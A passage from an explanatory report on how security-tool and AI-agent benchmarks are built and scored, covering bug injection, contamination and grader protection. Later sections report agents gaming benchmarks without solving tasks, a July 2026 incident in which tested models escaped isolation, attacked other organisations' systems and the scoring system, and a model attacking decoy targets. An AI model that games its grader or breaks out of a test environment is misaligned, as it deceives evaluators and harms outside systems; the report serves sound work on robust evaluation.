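| Overlap | Applicable | Applicable | Applicable |

Precision is missing from the middle column because a warning that matches no CVE may still describe a real flaw that nobody has published. An analyst could check such warnings by hand, but that would mean treating the program as ordinary production software. The discrimination rate requires a fixed version of the code for each flaw, which production software lacks.

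The later NIST article changes the rating for recall on software with CVEs from "limited" to "applicable". "Limited" seems better, because a tool's recall on a few published flaws is weak evidence of its recall on unpublished ones.

Synthetic suites support every measure, but the results may not carry over to real programs. A single measure can also mislead. On Juliet, one tool found 56% of the flaws of the types it looks for, the highest share among the eight tools, but it covered only 9% of the types in the suite. Another tool found 25% of the flaws of the types it looks for and covered 42% of the types in the suite.

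### Bug injection in SATE VI

For SATE VI, NIST tried to get all three characteristics by adding known bugs to real programs. The US intelligence research agency IARPA had already tried this in its STONESOUP project, which produced 7,770 test cases by inserting flawed snippets into 16 open-source programs. But the snippets were unrelated to the data or logic of the surrounding programs, so they did not resemble programmers' mistakes.

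Delaitre and colleagues therefore wanted bugs that used a program's existing data, looked like a person's work and went wrong on only a narrow range of inputs. A bug that broke the program constantly would be unrealistic, because its developers would have noticed. Each bug was also supposed to come with a proof of vulnerability. These were the programs:

| Program | Purpose | Existing bugs | Injected bugs | Method |
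|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireshark 1.2.0 | Analysing network traffic | 49 | 26 | Partly automatic |
| SQLite 3.21 | Database engine | 0 | 30 | Mostly automatic |
| Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) programs | Contest for automatic defence systems | 0 | Over 370 | Written by hand |
| DSpace 6.2 | Online document repository | 18 | 12 | Partly automatic |
| Sakai 11.2 | Learning management | 0 | 30 | Partly automatic |

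The DSpace numbers are those in the detailed results; a summary table in the report gives nine and four.

To add bugs to Wireshark, NIST wrote a program that searched the source code for promising places, such as loops that free memory or statements that write to an array. People then chose among these places and inserted the bugs. Nine of the 26 bugs imitated real ones from Wireshark's history.

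Putting many bugs into one program creates a problem that the report calls bug shadowing. Suppose one function crashes on any message longer than 100 bytes, and a later function has a bug that only a message longer than 200 bytes can trigger. Every message that could trigger the second bug crashes the program at the first, so no test can demonstrate the second bug. Some static analysers also can't continue past the first bug once it has made the program's state undefined.

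NIST reduced shadowing by placing bugs in rarely called functions that did not share test inputs. After adding each bug, the team reran the proofs for all earlier bugs. If a proof triggered the wrong bug, they repaired the conflict or removed a bug. Large numbers and ground truth therefore conflict even within a single program, because each added bug may hide another.

### Tools found the injected bugs more often

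Wireshark had enough bugs of both kinds to compare them. Three of the 11 tools found nothing, and the table gives the recall of the other eight.

| Tool | Existing bugs (49) | Injected bugs (26) |
|---|---|---|
| C | 18% | 31% |
| B | 16% | 19% |
| K | 10% | 12% |
| D | 10% | 31% |
| E | 6% | 35% |
| H | 6% | 35% |
| F | 2% | 42% |
| G | 0% | 31% |
| Average | 9% | 29% |

The average discrimination rate rose even more steeply, from 6% on existing bugs to 27% on injected ones.

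The ranking of the tools also changed, which is worse for anyone choosing between them. Tool F found the most injected bugs but only one of the 49 existing ones. Tool E found three existing bugs, although both tools found 12 of the 75 bugs overall.

NIST attributes part of the gap in recall between injected and existing bugs to complexity. Its analysts rated ten of the 26 injected bugs as simple, but only six of the 49 existing ones. The eight tools' average recall was 50% on simple bugs, 9% on medium ones, 6% on complex ones and 1% on extremely complex ones. If recall depended only on complexity, the mix of bugs in each group would give a recall of about 13% for existing bugs and 21% for injected ones, a gap of roughly nine percentage points. The actual gap was about 21 points. The complexity ratings are broad and partly subjective, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the injected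 bugs were easier in other ways too.

The gap also depends on the type of bug. These figures are averages across the same eight tools, and some bugs belong to more than one type.

| Type of bug | Recall on existing bugs | Recall on injected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer errors | 9% of 28 | 11% of 16 |
| Pointer errors | 12% of 13 | 32% of 20 |
| Calculation errors | 19% of 8 | 0% of 4 |
| Initialisation errors | 6% of 4 | 55% of 7 |

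Injected buffer errors were about as hard to find as real ones. Injected initialisation errors were much easier to find than real ones, while no tool found an injected calculation error. The initialisation and calculation results are based on very few bugs, but because the difference varies by bug type, a single correction is unlikely to make the injected bugs realistic.

Some of the injected bugs were practically impossible for static analysers to find. Nine of the 20 pointer errors came from adding a large offset, in one case ten times the packet's length, to a valid memory address. These are real bugs, but a tool that only reads the code can hardly tell that the new address is invalid. Delaitre and colleagues advise against using this type again. If no tool found any of the nine, average recall on the other 17 injected bugs was about 45%, five times the recall on existing bugs.

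More automation brought other faults. Many of the SQLite bugs depended on a variable that the program sets once and no attacker can control. In 14 cases, the "fixed" version contained a condition that could never be true, so the dangerous code never ran. A tool can correctly report nothing on such a version without being able to recognise a proper repair.

In DSpace, most tools had similar recall on existing and injected bugs, but their ability to distinguish flawed code from fixed code differed between the two. One tool had a discrimination rate of 33% on existing bugs and 58% on injected ones. NIST concludes that its injected bugs were recognisably different from real ones and that the injection process fell somewhat short.

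### Artificial bugs can also be too hard

The opposite may be true for fuzzers, according to Geng, Li and colleagues (2020) in *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities*. They compared 2,669 artificial bugs with 80 real memory vulnerabilities from 40 open-source products. The artificial bugs came from LAVA-M, the CGC programs and Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding contest that uses a descendant of LAVA. For the real vulnerabilities, the team rebuilt each program and traced its path to the crash, largely by hand.

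A program usually compares parts of the input with particular values before it reaches a bug. The first two rows of the table show what kind of value it compares. The third shows how often the program transforms the input before comparing it, for example by converting a number to another format. The last row gives the average cyclomatic complexity, which rises with the number of decision points in the code.

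| | LAVA-M | Rode0day | CGC | Real programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares a 32-bit integer | 92% | 87% | 21.5% | 17% |
| Compares a single character | 8% | 10% | 40% | 51% |
| Transforms the input | 0% | 8% | 40% | 62% |
| Average complexity | 8.6 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 8.1 |

LAVA-M and Rode0day use real programs, so the code around their bugs is about as complex as in ordinary software, but the bugs themselves are unlike real ones. CGC's bugs look more natural because experts designed them, but its programs are simpler than real software.

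Another difference is that a LAVA-M bug crashes the program as soon as the input contains the right value, while a real flaw often needs a further condition even after the program reaches the flawed line. In one vulnerability from 2009, for example, a function copies text into a 128-byte buffer, which does harm only if the text is too long to fit.

Geng and colleagues also found that 76% of the real memory vulnerabilities in their statistics were labelled "buffer overflow", compared with 12% of those in CGC, where "out-of-bounds write" was the largest group. This is weak evidence that the types of bug differ, because many buffer overflows are out-of-bounds writes and the people labelling each set may have preferred different terms.

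Their experiment is more informative. They made the bugs in one LAVA-M program, base64, more realistic by varying the kinds of value in the comparisons and by transforming the input before each comparison. They then ran the fuzzer AFL on each version five times, for five hours per run.

| Version of base64 | What AFL found |
|---|---|
| Original | Very few crashes |
| Varied comparisons | Far more crashes |
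| Transformed input | No crashes |
| Both changes | More than the original, fewer than with varied comparisons alone |

The first change helped AFL because a single character has only 256 possible values. The version with both changes, which was closest to real software, was significantly easier for AFL than the original. The original's unrealistic bugs had therefore made AFL look worse than it should, whereas NIST's unrealistic bugs had made most static analysers look better.

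The experiment covers only one program and one fuzzer, so it doesn't show that a more realistic suite would rank fuzzers differently. But Geng and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests it would. The fuzzer Angora found almost all of LAVA's bugs while AFL did much worse, yet AFL beat Angora on some real vulnerabilities in 24-hour tests.

### Measuring representativeness by API use

Few suite builders measure how closely their test cases resemble real software. Ranganath and Mitra wanted to do this for their suite, Ghera, by checking whether real Android apps had the same vulnerabilities as its test cases. This approach failed because most CVE entries for apps gave too little detail, and app stores usually offer only the latest version of an app, not the vulnerable one.

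They settled for an indirect measure based on application programming interfaces (APIs), the ready-made functions and settings that Android provides. Their reasoning was that a flaw is more likely to occur in real apps if many apps use the APIs involved in it. The procedure had four steps:

1. Select about 111,000 real apps for suitable versions of Android, of which about 105,000 could be analysed.
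2. List the APIs that Ghera's vulnerable apps use.
3. Remove those that almost every app needs, for example to draw a button. This left 601, of which the researchers judged 117 to be related to security.
4. Count how many real apps use each remaining API.

Of the 601 APIs, 481 (80%) each appeared in more than half of the real apps, as did 72 of the 117 security-related APIs (61%). Both shares were higher among the 200 most popular apps. Ranganath and Mitra conclude that Ghera is representative of real apps.

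That conclusion is too strong. Two apps that write to a file use the same API, even if one saves a high score and the other saves a password where any app can read it. The measure doesn't account for what the data is, how it reaches the API or what checks it passes on the way. Ranganath and Mitra acknowledge these limits and call the measure weak.

They also ran a statistical test for each API, with the null hypothesis that Ghera's apps use it no more often than real apps do. They counted an API as representative if the test failed to reject this hypothesis, as it did for 414 of the 601 APIs. But failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't confirm it, so this is poor evidence that Ghera's apps resemble real ones.

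*BenchPress* (Mitra, Ranganath and Narkar, 2019) made the measure's weakness clearer by applying it to four Android suites and 226,000 apps. ICCBench and UBCBench are small suites of information leaks. An API counts as "relevant" if Android developers discuss it on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

| Suite | Test cases | Relevant APIs | Used by over 60% of real apps | Test cases that crashed |
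|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBench | 211 | 769 | 73% | 32 |
| Ghera | 60 | 504 | 67% | 0 |
| ICCBench | 24 | 70 | 79% | 0 |
| UBCBench | 16 | 98 | 81% | 3 |

The paper calls all four representative, and it's unclear what result would have counted as a failure. The two smallest suites have the highest percentages because a suite can score well by using only a few very common APIs. For example, a suite with one app that used only one popular API would score 100%.

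Measuring API use also doesn't establish whether the test cases work. Mitra and colleagues could not rebuild ten of DroidBench's test cases for newer versions of Android, and another 32 crashed when run, as did three of UBCBench's. All 35 also crashed on the versions of Android they were made for, so the newer platform can't be the whole explanation. Mitra and colleagues question whether these test cases are valid.

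The method is more useful for finding gaps. Real apps used about 26,000 APIs that appeared in none of the four suites. Mitra and colleagues examined 270 of those that came up in security discussions and found 17 that could lead to vulnerabilities. One of these was a second version of a function for loading web pages. Ghera already included a flaw based on the first version, and the second can probably be misused in the same way.

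However, the automatic method for identifying security-related APIs was crude. It selected any API mentioned in a discussion with a security-related tag, even if the discussion was about something else. It classed 494 of Ghera's 504 relevant APIs as security-related.

NIST's comparison of real and injected bugs is a more direct check, because it tests whether tools perform similarly on both. But it requires many real bugs with known locations, and suite builders have too few of these.

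### How test data ages

Even a realistic test set becomes less realistic as software, networks and attacks change. A well-known example comes from 1998 and 1999, when MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detectors developed with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

The laboratory faced the same trade-off as NIST. Recorded traffic from a working network is realistic, but nobody knows for certain which parts of it are attacks. Launching known attacks on a working network would supply the answers, but few administrators would agree to it. The title of a paper on the first evaluation, *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* (1999), refers to this difficulty. The laboratory instead built a test network, generated ordinary-looking traffic and mixed in its own attacks on Unix, Windows NT and Cisco equipment. This gave it plenty of data with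 known answers, but the data's realism depended on how well the simulation worked.

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, called the evaluation a monumental undertaking but considered some of its methods questionable and possibly biased. One of his complaints was that the laboratory had published little about how it validated the test data. This is a serious gap because false alarms come from harmless traffic. If the simulated traffic is tidier than real traffic, a detector that flags anything unusual will perform very well on the test network but be useless on a real one.

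The evaluations did not continue in the same form after 1999. But the 1998 traffic became the basis of a dataset for the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, and researchers tested detectors on that dataset for many years. The dataset's age does not make its labels wrong, but a good score on it is weak evidence that a detector can protect a network with different machines, services and attackers.

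Changes to Android have made some labels in its benchmark suites false, as with DroidBench's log-file leaks, and the suites' apps may also stop resembling current ones. Mitra and colleagues found no evidence that DroidBench's flaws could still be exploited on the versions of Android in use in 2019, even in the test cases that ran.

### Pairs of real releases

One way to handle the trade-off is to collect real vulnerabilities from many programs instead of searching for enough of them in one. *Introducing the OpenSSF CVE Benchmark* (Van Schaik, 2020) describes such a suite from the Open Source Security Foundation. It launched with 218 published vulnerabilities from open-source JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Each is a paired test case, with the project's code from before and after the patch.

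Van Schaik mainly argues that synthetic suites don't resemble real code, because almost any odd-looking snippet in them is a genuine flaw. Real vulnerabilities often involve several components. For example, a user's text may enter through a web framework, pass through the application's own functions and do damage in a library that builds web pages. Volunteers can hardly keep a synthetic suite up to date with all the popular frameworks.

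He also claims that synthetic suites can't measure false alarms because they don't include patched versions. That is wrong about Juliet, one of his examples, because its test cases contain both flawed and repaired code. The argument about realism doesn't depend on this claim.

If a tool finds half of the 218 vulnerabilities, its detection rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a strong tool from a weak one, but not to compare tools on a type of flaw that appears only ten times. People can keep the suite current by adding new vulnerabilities as projects publish and fix them.

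The suite still has the gap in NIST's table, because it checks for false alarms only at the places where developers fixed a known vulnerability. False alarms elsewhere in the same project don't lower a tool's score. An evaluator could fill this gap by checking a random sample of the other warnings by hand, as NIST did in SATE V. The suite also leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered or published, which may be harder for tools to find.

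### Separate results for each kind of test case

The other answer is to use several kinds of test case and report the results for each kind separately, so that the ranking doesn't depend on the mix. In Wireshark, where 35% of the bugs were injected, tool C found 23% of all the bugs and tool F found 16%. If more than about 59% had been injected, F would have won, even though it found almost none of the existing bugs.

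When separately reported results disagree, those on real vulnerabilities should generally count most in choosing a tool, because the buyer's own software will contain real ones. Synthetic suites are better for checking which types of flaw a tool covers and which kinds of code it analyses incorrectly. Injected bugs should count in a ranking only if tools find them about as often as existing bugs of the same type, a condition that SATE VI's pointer and initialisation errors would not meet.

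The two answers work well together, and a company can apply both to its own software. Delaitre and colleagues suggest that buyers who test tools on their own code replace CVEs with bugs they have already identified. A company that has kept the versions from before and after each repair already has paired test cases from the kind of code it wants to check.

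## What changes when the detector is a language model or an agent

When the tool is a language model, a company's own repaired bugs have another advantage, because they are probably not in the model's training data. A model may do well on a public suite because it memorised the answers from the internet text and code it was trained on. Agents can also run commands during the test, so they may find the answers or interfere with the grader (the code, person or model that decides whether an answer is correct).

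### How answers reach a model

The simplest form of contamination is training on the suite itself. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) think current models probably saw Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark in training. They cite a comparison of software-engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked test cases than on others. Even a model that never trained on Juliet can get the type of flaw from file names such as "CWE89_SQL_Injection".

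A model can also learn the answers from write-ups of the flaws. Even if a team keeps a new suite secret, each published vulnerability in it has a CVE entry, a patch and perhaps a blog post about how to trigger it. A model trained on these may recognise the flawed function and report the flaw without analysing the code. Suites of real vulnerabilities can hardly avoid this problem, because their labels come from the same public records.

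Finally, an agent may look up the answer during the test. It might find an advisory on the web, or the test environment might include the project's history, with the later fix in it. Using a suite newer than the model does not prevent this.

A little arithmetic shows how contamination can reverse a ranking. If a model can solve a share r of the test cases by analysis and already knows the answers to a share c, and the known cases are no easier than the rest, then

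score = c + (1 − c)r

Model A solves 50% of the cases by analysis and has memorised no answers, so it scores 50%. Model B solves only 40% by analysis but has memorised 30% of the answers, so it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%.

### Three checks on a false-alarm filter

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents can filter out static analysers' false alarms. The researchers ran four analysers on the OWASP Benchmark's 2,740 test cases, and 1,303 of the 1,325 safe cases triggered a warning from at least one analyser. Agents then read the warnings and the code and decided whether each vulnerability was real. The best combination, the agent framework SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, cut the share of safe cases flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%.

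The Benchmark and its labels are public, so the agents could have produced that result from memory. Xiong and Zhang switched off web browsing where they could, to stop the agents from looking up the answers, and then ran three checks for memorisation.

The first probe was to give each model only a test case's file name, such as "BenchmarkTest00171", and ask whether the case was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%. Since 51.6% of the cases in the suite are vulnerable, answering "vulnerable" every time would also score 51.6%. The results therefore show no sign that the models had memorised which file names went with which labels. But a model might still recognise a test case from its code without knowing its file name. A stronger probe would show the code with the decisive lines removed, since a model that still did better than chance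 would have to be using memory or some other clue.

For the second check, Xiong and Zhang searched all 15,636 records of the models' work on the safe cases for phrases such as "I've seen this before". They found no claim of having seen the suite. This is weak evidence that the models hadn't seen it, because a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it.

The mistakes on vulnerable cases are more informative. In a separate test, the best combination dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities as false alarms, including about 1% of the database attacks and 85% of the weak hashing cases. A model that remembered the labels would be unlikely to make so many mistakes, or to make them so unevenly.

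For the third check, Xiong and Zhang drew new test cases from five C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. They chose versions from early 2026, 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. The static analyser CodeQL produced 804 usable warnings, and two people labelled a random 50 of them, agreeing on 43 before they discussed the rest. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 identified 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 correct warnings.

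Nobody had published labels for these warnings, so the model can't have memorised them. Xiong and Zhang call the set contamination-free, which is a little too strong, because the warnings came from new versions of existing projects and many may concern code that was already public when the model was trained. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 99% for the share of false alarms identified. At least 12 of the 22 false alarms were about whether the program ever used a certain variable, which an agent can settle with a text search. The result shows that the agent can do useful work on unfamiliar warnings, but it doesn't show how much memory contributed to its OWASP score.

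### Five types of contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the remedy that fails against each type, which makes it easier to see what a set of checks has left out.

| Type | What the model obtains | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test case or its label, during training | Keep the test cases private |
| Derivative | The material behind the test case, such as an advisory | Trace the sources, and require the model to combine several |
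| Temporal | An outcome that became public before training ended | Use outcomes that were still unknown at that point |
| Distributional | A pattern that many test cases share | Change the details and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Isolate the agent and review its record |

A private test set stops only direct contamination. If its flaws come from published advisories, the model may know them anyway.

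Xiong and Zhang's name probe covers part of the first type, and their new warnings cover most of the first three. Switching off browsing reduced the risk of the fifth, but they searched the records for mentions of earlier exposure, not for answers found during the run. None of the checks tests for the fourth type, which is a real risk with the OWASP Benchmark because its test cases reuse the same tricks.

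In one safe case, the program uses the visitor's input in a database query only if (7 × 18) + 106 is 200 or less. The result is 232, so the input never reaches the query. A model that has seen many such cases may have learned that an odd-looking sum means "safe". Changing 106 to 50 would test for this, because the result would be 176, the input would reach the query, and the correct answer would become "vulnerable".

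Acquired contamination differs from the other four because it is specific to a single run of a test. A suite's makers can't promise that no agent will look up the answers, since that depends on how the tester sets up the network and what the agent does. Angulo and colleagues therefore want whoever publishes a score to report the controls used in that run. They accept "unknown" as an entry.

Of the 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports that Angulo and colleagues examined, none addressed all five types of contamination. The categories need clearer boundaries. When two outside readers applied them to 29 of the documents, their agreement on acquired contamination was poor (kappa = 0.24), and they often disagreed about whether the category applied.

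### Reproducible test cases and unseen ones

Language models worsen the tradeoff between open and secret suites. An open, fixed suite is easy to reproduce but also easy to train on. Using a fresh or secret suite makes both harder. Four designs handle this tradeoff in different ways.

| Design | Can outsiders reproduce a score? | Are scores comparable over time? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
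| Dated test cases | Yes | Only until newer models train on them | Newer cases may be harder or easier |
| Regular replacement | Yes, once the organiser publishes a round | Only if old and new tools take the same round | Rounds may share patterns |
| Held-back set | No, except through the organiser | Yes, while it stays secret | Labels go unchecked, and cases may leak |
| Stable core with a changing part | Yes, for the core | Yes, for the core | Models gradually learn the core |

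If test cases are dated, an evaluator can check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on flaws published before and after its training data ended. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this with a suite of 1,507 vulnerabilities from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older flaws and 12.5% on the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% and 5.6%. None of the four models tested showed a statistically significant difference, and Wang and colleagues concluded that contamination had little effect.

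That conclusion is weakly supported for GPT-4.1, because only 142 flaws were new to it and the data are consistent with a true gap of up to about eight percentage points. The check also no longer works for models with training data from after April 2025, the date of CyberGym's newest vulnerability, because the suite has no cases that are new to them.

A large gap would be just as hard to interpret, because the model might have seen the older cases in training or the newer cases might be harder. Running an older model on both sets would help. If neither set was in its training data, the difference between its scores would show how much harder the newer set is.

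Replacing the test cases regularly keeps them new. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compares a good security suite to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. Fuzzing competitions already run new rounds every few months. The organiser could use agents to produce new cases cheaply, but if the agent that writes them overlooks the same flaws as the agent under test, the suite won't test for those flaws.

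BB Arena, a commercial service, tests models on a private set of 100 websites and web services with vulnerabilities. According to BB Arena, on 25 November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 and Grok 4.6 had solved 21. The operator says models can't have trained on these targets, but it also sells similar ones for training AI. A customer's model could therefore learn the operator's style without training on any of the test cases, which is distributional contamination. A private set also becomes less secret with use, because testing a model that runs on a company's servers involves sending content from the targets to those servers.

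Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a stable core for comparisons over time, supplemented by tasks from recent vulnerabilities. This seems the best of the four for most purposes, because scores on one part can be checked against scores on the other. Suppose a model scores 60% on the core and 50% on the recent tasks, and its successor scores 85% and 52%. If the recent tasks are about equally difficult each time, most of the apparent improvement comes from familiarity with the core. Publishing only a combined score would hide this.

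A more radical solution is to have agents look for flaws that nobody knows about. Korda and Evron evaluated their tool this way, on eight open-source projects. FrontierCyber, a suite run by the security company Irregular, also uses real systems with no planted flaws, although some of its tasks can involve known vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for two of OpenAI's models:

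| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Finding an unknown flaw is strong evidence of ability, because the model can't have memorised a published answer. But this test can't measure recall, the share of all flaws that a detector finds. The difficulty of the tasks is also uncertain, because both models did better on the "hard" ones than on the "medium" ones. Once someone publishes a newly found flaw, it is no longer an unseen test case for later models.

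### When the agent can attack the test

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a security benchmark must itself withstand attack by the agent it tests. The benchmark measures how well the agent finds and exploits weaknesses in software, but the test environment is also software, and its containers, configuration files and scoring program can have weaknesses too. If the target is a carefully checked cryptographic library and the environment is an ordinary Linux machine, attacking the environment may be easier than finding a flaw in the library. An agent that succeeds this way gets a high score without doing the task.

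*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten popular benchmarks for agents, covering work such as programming and web browsing, and found that an agent could get a near-perfect score on nine of them without solving a single task. On four suites whose basic design was sound, repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. The audit did not measure how many published scores are wrong, and it did not concentrate on security suites. But an agent built to find vulnerabilities is at least as likely as other agents to notice such weaknesses.

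In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings. According to Angulo and colleagues, the operator first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that they had been attacking the scoring system. The incident shows that isolation can fail, though it is little evidence of how often this happens.

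Instructing the agent being tested not to cheat is not enough, because the score would then depend on whether it complies. Abdelnabi and colleagues call such restraints inner protections and want evaluators to add outer ones, which limit what the agent can access, whatever it tries to do.

They also say that the environment must be more secure than the target. That would be very hard to establish, and a weaker condition may be enough: attacking the environment should cost more than solving the task, and the evaluator should notice a successful attack. They propose a similar test, in which an evaluator tells an agent to cheat and gives it a budget of, say, $10,000. If the agent fails, the environment is secure enough for tasks that cost less than that. The evaluator has to repeat the test for each new generation of agents, since a stronger agent may succeed for less.

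### Protecting the grader

The most important defence is to keep the answers and the grader where the agent can't reach them. The agent works on one machine and submits a file. A separate machine runs that file on a clean copy of the target program and records what happens. The grader ignores the agent's report of success, because the agent could have influenced it.

This arrangement also prevents an honest mistake, because a crash caused by the agent's own code would not occur on a clean copy of the target. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that writes a test program with a buffer overflow in it. When the program crashes, the agent attributes the crash to the target, and a grader that looks only for a crash gives it credit. Something similar happened when Zhang and Chen's agent first tried to trigger the zstd flaw, and the bad write was in the agent's own code.

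A second defence is to hide random marker values, known as canaries, in places an honest solver has no reason to look. If one appears in an agent's answer, the evaluator knows the agent looked where it shouldn't have, and discards the score. Finding no marker proves much less, because an agent could read the answers without copying the marker.

OpenAI placed decoy targets in a simulated version of ExploitGym, a benchmark suite that tests whether models can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. R&D World reported in September 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of samples, while GPT-6 Astra avoided them and solved 1.3% of samples legitimately. We can't tell from this result alone whether Astra avoided the decoys because it kept to the task or because it recognised them.

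Finally, evaluators can review the record of the agent's commands, files and web requests. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Endor Labs, a security company, did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra on programming tasks. The company flagged 16 instances of possible cheating and cleared all of them before publishing the score. Flagged instances therefore need a closer look before they are counted as cheating. The record must also come from outside the agent's environment. In the July incident, the records had been altered, so they couldn't show whether the isolation had held.

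### Real flaws missing from the answer list

An agent can lose points for reporting a real flaw that isn't on the answer list. This can happen with any detection tool, but it becomes more common as tools get better at finding flaws that people have missed.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments with CyberGym, agents had to write an input that triggered a particular vulnerability. In 759 cases, the input also crashed the patched version of the program, so the grader marked it as a failure. Wang and colleagues ran these inputs on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused a crash. They traced those crashes to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

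Wang and colleagues also found 18 cases in which the original patch had not fully fixed the flaw. In these cases, the agent may have triggered the right vulnerability, and the problem was the incomplete patch. They replaced the partly fixed versions with later ones that contain a complete repair.

Whether an unlisted flaw should count depends on what the evaluator asked. In Xiong and Zhang's study, agents had to decide whether a given warning was correct. Many warnings about weak cryptography were false, but the same code displayed internal error details to the user. Agents noticed this and judged the warning correct. Displaying those details may be a real problem, but the answer was still wrong because the warning was about cryptography. If the task had been to find any flaw in the code, marking the agents down would have been unfair.

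DeepSeek Chat often drifted from one task to the other. In 145 cases, it was right when Xiong and Zhang just showed it the code but wrong when it worked as an agent. Each time, it changed its verdict on safe code to "vulnerable", often citing something unrelated to the warning.

For open-ended searches, an evaluator can correct the score by checking a sample of the reports that don't match the answer list. Suppose an agent makes 50 reports and 20 match the list, for a precision of 40%. The evaluator checks ten of the other 30 at random and finds that four are real. About 12 of the 30 are then likely to be real, so a better estimate of precision is (20 + 12)/50 = 64%, though a sample of only ten makes this estimate rough.

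The evaluator can also add the confirmed flaws to the answer list, but then has to rescore every tool on the new list. The evaluator should check unlisted reports from all the tools equally, because checking only one agent's reports will make the new list favour that agent.

### Grading by triggering the flaw

CyberGym grades an agent by running the input it produces, so the grader doesn't have to interpret the agent's explanation. For each task, the agent gets a short description of a known vulnerability, the source code from before the repair, and a working copy of the program. It can try as many inputs as its time or step limit allows and see the result of each. The grader then runs the agent's input on the old and repaired versions, both compiled with checks such as AddressSanitizer. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes and the repaired one doesn't.

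In one successful run, the description said that a function for reading images failed when a certain block of data was shorter than five bytes. The agent, using GPT-4.1, read the function, found a sample image in the project and made a version with a short block. That version had no effect, but when the agent added one byte, the program read past the end of its memory.

This is strong evidence that the agent triggered the right flaw, but it limits the suite to flaws that such checks can detect. CyberGym covers only memory errors and similar faults, mostly in C and C++.

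A CyberGym score isn't a detection rate either, because the task description already gives the type of flaw and its approximate location. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. The suite also has no safe programs, and failed attempts are not penalised, so the score doesn't measure false alarms.

Scores have risen quickly since the suite appeared. The 2025 figures below come from Wang and colleagues. The April 2026 figures come from *Section 3* (a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards), and the June figures come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

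| Date | Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| 2025 | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 22.0% (on 300 of the tasks) |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% |

Scores above 80% were common on CyberGym and similar suites by November 2026, according to *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心.

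Much of this improvement must be real, because recent models also find vulnerabilities that nobody knew about, including some in Firefox. But all of CyberGym's vulnerabilities were public by April 2025, so some of the improvement may come from training on the patches and write-ups, and the published scores don't show how much.

The suite is also losing its ability to rank the best models. GPT-5.5-Cyber leads Claude Mythos 5 by 1.8 percentage points, but with 1,507 tasks, the difference between two such scores has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, not counting run-to-run variation. A paired comparison would be more precise, but it requires the results for each task. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by depthfirst, a company that sells security tools, attributes some of the remaining failures to constraints in the test set-up rather than to the agents, and argues that the main version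 of the suite has served its purpose.

Newer suites leave more room for improvement. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June 2026, and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 48.5% in November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends the original suite to cover finding a vulnerability without being told about it and then repairing it.

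## Applying the four properties to evaluations of AI systems

Benchmarks can also test AI systems. A buyer may want to know whether a model writes correct code, or whether an attacker can take control of it through an email. The four properties still apply, but each must be interpreted differently.

| Property | When testing a detection tool | When testing an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | The verdict is true, for the reason the tool gives | The grade or safety finding is true, and the recorded behaviour supports it |
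| Reproducibility | Same files, platform and tool version | Same tasks, model version, prompts, settings and supporting software |
| Fairness | Test cases favour no detection technique | Tasks, prompts, supporting software and grader favour no family of models |
| Comparability | All tools face the same test cases | All models face the same tasks, with the same tools, time and number of attempts |

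Supporting software sends the model its instructions, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. An evaluator who develops the prompts and this software with one company's model may unintentionally favour that model. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a study in which changing only the prompt produced performance gaps of up to 40% in translating code between programming languages.

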